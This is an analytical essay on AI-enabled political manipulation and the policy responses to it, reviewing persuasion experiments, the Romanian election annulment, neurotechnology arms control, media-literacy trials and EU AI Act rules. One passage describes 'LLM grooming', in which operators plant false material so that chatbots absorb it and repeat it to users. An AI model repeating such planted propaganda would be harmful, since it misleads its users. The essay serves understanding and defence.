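The experiments differ from a real campaign mainly in how they get people's attention. Researchers paid participants to take part, although those in the 2025 study could have left after two exchanges and most stayed much longer. A covert campaign has to find people willing to talk politics with a stranger. Suppose it messages a million voters, 2 per cent of them have a full conversation, and one in 20 of those changes their vote. That is 1,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close election. Maschmeyer allows that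 disinformation may be useful where opinion is narrowly divided. Another difference is that the participants heard only one side, whereas voters in an election hear both.

### Evidence from real campaigns

Plenty of evidence shows that governments and political groups use AI for manipulation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites an assessment by the EU's diplomatic service that generative AI makes foreign influence operations easier and cheaper to run. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, the method that worked in their experiments. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* describes tests of eight language models and concludes that anyone could use technology already on sale to build bots that adopt personas and join real conversations.

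Evidence of the effects of AI-enabled manipulation is much scarcer, partly because official bodies tend to study other questions. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), for example, examines how Russia and China have built AI into their strategies and operations. This helps governments know what to expect from the two countries, but it doesn't measure how many citizens have changed their minds.

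The same gap exists for attempts to manipulate chatbots. Operators publish false material for models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to absorb and repeat, which CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (2025) calls "LLM grooming". This could be powerful because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and operators would not have to win their attention, since the user starts the conversation. But for it to work, the false claim has to get into the model's training data or search results, the model has to repeat it without a warning, and the user has to believe it. Examples of chatbots repeating propaganda show that the first two can happen, but not that users believe the claims.

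Deepfakes have had more publicity than measurable effect. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording caused its defeat. In January 2024 a political consultant used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to call thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire and discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Biden won easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot. Either fake might have changed some votes, but without a comparison group there is no way to know how many.

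The most serious recent case is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote. The government then released intelligence files describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, with paid influencers and thousands of accounts that became active shortly before the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

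The files contained evidence of coordination and undeclared spending. They suggested Russian involvement but did not prove that Russia ran the campaign. They gave no estimate of how many votes the campaign won, and the methods they described did not require generative AI. Georgescu, or at least his kind of politics, clearly also had genuine support. After the authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with about 41 per cent of the vote before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan.

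Even so, the campaign led the court to cancel a national election, because the court believed that manipulation had distorted the vote. Many Romanians took the cancellation as proof that the system was rigged against them.

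## The countermeasures he proposes and how they have fared

Mantellassi's GCSP post of November 2020 proposed four remedies. Schools should teach children from a young age how to judge sources and how news travels on social media. Governments should give platforms a reason to adopt algorithms that do not reward divisive content; he said such algorithms already existed. Privacy law should stop companies from hoarding personal data, to make it harder for campaigns to target people. And users should think before they share. He did not want to leave the problem to technology companies, because that would increase their influence over politics, but he warned that overly aggressive control of platforms could set "a dangerous precedent for censorship".

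The 2023 brief by Rickli and colleagues makes five recommendations. Governments should agree international rules on subversion ("subversion control"). They should build societal resilience, meaning a population's ability to withstand manipulation, starting in basic schooling. They should regulate AI and neurotechnology internationally and support research into what counts as an attack on the mind. Finally, they should monitor new technology with the help of "polymath" thinkers who understand both the science and the politics, so that they are prepared for the next technology like ChatGPT. The brief cites GCSP's own Polymath Initiative as an example of such skills.

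Education is the only remedy that clearly appears in both lists. The second list omits the redesign of feeds, limits on what social media companies collect and the advice to individual users, and relies mostly on states and treaties. This follows from the diagnosis of the main problem, which changed from a business model in 2020 to hostile governments by 2023. A parliament can regulate only the former. The second list also omits the warning about censorship, although it gives governments more to do.

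Reasonable evidence supports two of the abandoned remedies. The feed experiment on X found that demoting hostile posts slightly reduces dislike between parties. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments and found that prompting people to think about accuracy cut their intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. The case for privacy law as a defence against manipulation is weaker than it looked in 2020, because chatbots persuade almost as well without a personal profile.

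### Subversion control

Governments already limit war through international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, and through arms control. Rickli and colleagues argue in their brief that both depend on ideas of "attack" and "weapon" that assume physical force, territory and visible damage. Unlike a missile, a network of fake accounts doesn't cross a border or leave a crater, so a government can run one without doing anything that other states have agreed to treat as aggression. Rickli and colleagues propose filling this gap with rules of responsible behaviour, red lines, bans and non-binding "soft law". They also ask researchers to set thresholds for what counts as an "attack", a "weapon" or an "injury" when the target is the mind.

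Pierrick Devidal (2026), a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, denies that there is a legal vacuum. He writes that humanitarian law governs cognitive operations in armed conflict as it governs any others, and that human rights law applies in both war and peace. There is still a gap in the law, though "vacuum" overstates it. Devidal also points out that humanitarian law allows armies to deceive and manipulate an enemy as long as they respect its other rules, so it permits some of what worries Rickli and colleagues. It also mostly applies in armed conflict, whereas many influence campaigns take place in peacetime. The peacetime rule against intervening in another state's affairs prohibits coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether lying to voters counts as coercion.

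The three terms would be difficult to define. If injury includes false belief, every election campaign injures people, and if it includes lost trust in government, an honest report on corruption does too. The Democratic Party emails that Russia leaked in 2016 were largely genuine, so a rule about falsehood would not have covered them.

A campaign's method may be easier to define than its harm. Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, a brief from the EU's Institute for Security Studies, recommend an existing test called DIDI, for deception, intention, disruption and interference. Analysts ask whether a campaign hides its source or purpose, is meant to cause harm, causes disruption out of proportion to any benefit, and is part of a covert effort to destabilise a society. Deception is probably the best basis for a treaty, because a rule against governments posing as another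 country's citizens would not require anyone to decide what is true.

Even a rule this narrow would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, which are large and have few other uses, but a language model that writes propaganda can also write advertisements and homework, and some models run on a laptop. A treaty could ban only certain uses, and other governments would usually learn of a violation after it happened, if at all.

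They would then have to prove who was responsible. Devidal says real cases are difficult to identify with certainty. Platforms can sometimes trace fake accounts to a particular contractor, but the government that hired the contractor can deny it, and much of the evidence belongs to private companies.

Many governments also benefit from subversion. In 1936 the League of Nations sponsored a convention against hostile radio propaganda. Its members promised to stop broadcasts that incited foreign populations to disorder, but Germany, Italy and Japan did not join. Democracies would also be tempted to break such an agreement. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines.

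The danger of abuse is more serious than any of this, because it would remain even if every government complied. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for information security at the United Nations. Under the code, states would help curb information that undermines other countries' political stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". A government could use such a rule against exiled journalists or foreign broadcasters, and Western governments opposed the code. The code is uncomfortably close to subversion control, and a treaty that Russia and China would sign might well need similar wording. Rickli and colleagues don't discuss this risk.

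A modest agreement might still be worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale, but it gives governments an agreed standard for condemning violators. A norm against secret interference in foreign elections could work the same way. It would do little to reduce the "first use" pressures the brief warns about, because a government that cannot check whether its rivals are complying has little reason to feel safer.

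### Arms control and rights for the brain

At UNIDIR, Mantellassi returned to arms control with a narrower subject, neurotechnology. He and Madziwa consider how disarmament bodies might deal with it, and order the areas they cover by urgency. They start with export controls because companies are already selling the devices. Governments would have to decide which devices or components to restrict without obstructing medical treatment. The US Commerce Department has asked industry for its views on controlling brain-computer interfaces, and the EU is working on its own controls.

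Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that connected brain devices could give hackers new ways to spy, sabotage or spread disinformation, a risk they say nobody has examined as a question of international security. Their next concern is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where governments already struggle to agree on what human control means. Agreement would be harder if soldiers operated weapons through neural interfaces, because they might not be able to tell the machine's suggestions from their own thoughts.

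Finally, Mantellassi and Madziwa consider the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which are broad enough to cover a device that delivered a toxic agent to the brain. If a device fell outside both, governments would first have to work out whether it was a weapon at all, one of the questions the 2023 brief left to researchers. They think governments may eventually need new approaches, but that these are "premature for now".

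That seems right, given how little the devices can do so far. But the primer doesn't develop subversion control, and its arms-control chapter mentions disinformation only as something that hackers might spread through brain devices. The primer has a different co-author and purpose, so this doesn't show that Mantellassi has given up the idea.

Civilian protections have advanced further. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, an early example of what campaigners call "neurorights". In August 2023, the month the brief appeared, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a consumer headset. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding and, according to the Human Rights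 Research Center, mainly addresses peacetime governance, not military use. None of these measures would restrain a foreign intelligence service, but they could reduce the brain data it could buy or steal.

### Can people learn to resist?

The idea of resilience may have lasted better because a country can build it without anyone else's agreement. It is central to GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), which Rickli wrote with Tobias Knappe. They define cognitive security as a condition in which unwanted influence cannot alter how people think. They recommend public awareness, with Sweden's handbook *Don't Be Fooled* as a model, and teaching about disinformation from primary school, as in Finland. They also want laws to protect privacy and neurorights, and technology that rewards agreement, such as Polis, a platform Taiwan has used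 to consult citizens on legislation. These recommendations are closer to Mantellassi's 2020 list than to the one Rickli signed in 2023, and they do not mention subversion control.

Rickli and Knappe describe resilience as "deterrence by denial", meaning that attackers will not bother if they expect to fail. That makes sense for an invasion, which is enormously expensive, but is less convincing for a campaign that costs pennies per conversation and can be worth running even if it fails with nearly everyone. Resilience could reduce the damage from such a campaign without deterring the attacker.

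The two researchers cite a study in which training showed signs of working after three minutes, but they don't say how large the effect was or how long it lasted. Finland's experience is hard to interpret because Finns also have unusually high trust in their news media, so randomised trials are a better guide.

For a 2020 paper in *PNAS*, Guess and colleagues showed people Facebook's short tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 per cent, and that of educated Indians recruited online by 17.5 per cent. The researchers could still detect the American effect several weeks later, but not the Indian one. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

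Other researchers warn people about manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating or emotional language, before people encounter them. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran such warnings as short advertisements on YouTube. Viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques when tested within a day. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that written and video warnings can work for a month, while the benefit of games fades sooner. Reminders helped, mainly by refreshing people's memory of the lesson.

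The effects of longer teaching seem to last longer. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 13,000 school students in the Indian state of Bihar to media-literacy classes on false health claims or to a control group. Four months after the classes, the students who took them were still better at telling true information from false, including on politics, and some of the benefit had reached their parents. This study is the strongest support for the school lessons that Mantellassi has recommended since 2020.

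Hoes and colleagues (2024) found in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that media-literacy tips made people less likely to believe false claims but also less likely to believe true ones. A clumsy lesson could therefore help an attacker who wants citizens to trust nothing. Another reason for caution is that the trials tested headlines and fairly crude tricks. A student who has learned to spot scapegoating may have no defence against a chatbot's stream of relevant arguments.

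### What European law now requires

Rickli and colleagues named the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, as a promising example of regulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports that the Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

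The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the non-binding guidelines require a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. This test is hard to meet for an election campaign. Researchers with full access to people's feeds have struggled to link Russian posts to votes, and a regulator would also have to explain why a changed vote was a significant harm.

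The Act also leaves out much of the activity that the 2023 brief is about. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, according to Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law. The Act says that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. Rickli and colleagues proposed technology regulation as a stopgap because they thought international law did not cover cognitive warfare, but European legislators have left the military part of the problem to international law.

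The labelling rules are newer. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that companies must design chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI and put machine-readable marks in the content their systems generate. Anyone who deploys a deepfake must disclose it, and anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control must disclose that too. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

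Labels will help people recognise AI-generated material from companies that obey the law. A covert operator will not label its material and can use an open model that adds no marks. Labels also do not show whether content is false, because the requirement applies to an honest party advertisement made with AI but not to a lie typed by hand.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed a different set of rules, those for "high-risk" systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to influence how people vote, so the stricter duties on the makers of such systems will arrive 16 months late. The Omnibus also banned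 AI designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. This ban directly addresses the use of deepfakes to abuse women, which Mantellassi described in 2022.

### Defences that threaten rights

Writing on behalf of defence researchers in the Netherlands and Australia, Van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* that if AI lets attackers work faster than human defenders can, defenders should use AI too. Others have proposed a system to alert NATO to hostile campaigns, and software that automatically writes and distributes replies to false claims.

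In *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) object that such systems can endanger the democracies they are meant to protect. The three Leiden University lawyers published the paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* with funding from a Dutch project on military AI. They start with privacy. To distinguish a foreign agent from an ordinary citizen, a system needs data on both, so the government ends up monitoring its own population.

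It will also make mistakes. Suppose a system checks ten million posts a day, of which 10,000 belong to a foreign campaign. If it catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 9,500 posts correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so more than nine out of ten flags will be false alarms. Lahmann and colleagues think officials will tend to trust the machine anyway, so even a system built only for monitoring can lead to censorship. Van Diggelen's team considered letting AI go beyond monitoring and, as a last resort, remove messages or punish their authors.

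European human rights law does not let a government restrict speech merely because it is false. The government needs a specific aim, such as national security, and must show a direct connection between the speech and the threat. Lahmann and colleagues argue that the evidence about influence campaigns is too weak to show this connection. They add that foreign operators often amplify domestic stories, so removing a campaign's messages would also silence citizens who believe those stories. And if people fear punishment for mistakes, they may keep quiet about things that are true.

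The experiments on persuasive chatbots, published two months later, slightly weaken the point about evidence, though they did not involve real campaigns. They don't help distinguish foreign posts from domestic ones, so the objection about privacy and false alarms is as strong as before.

Lahmann and colleagues suggest that the EU's precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious but uncertain risk, could still justify AI defences under strict conditions. A law would have to authorise the system, its use would have to be proportionate, and an authority would first have to declare a crisis that seriously threatened public security or health. Outside such a crisis, they would rely on the Digital Services Act, which already obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections.

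That limit is sensible for a pandemic or a war but harder to apply to elections, where manipulation is most likely to matter and the people declaring the crisis may be candidates themselves. Romania's court had to make a similar judgment within days. An independent court would be a better safeguard than a minister, but it would still need evidence of who ran a manipulation campaign and what effect it had.
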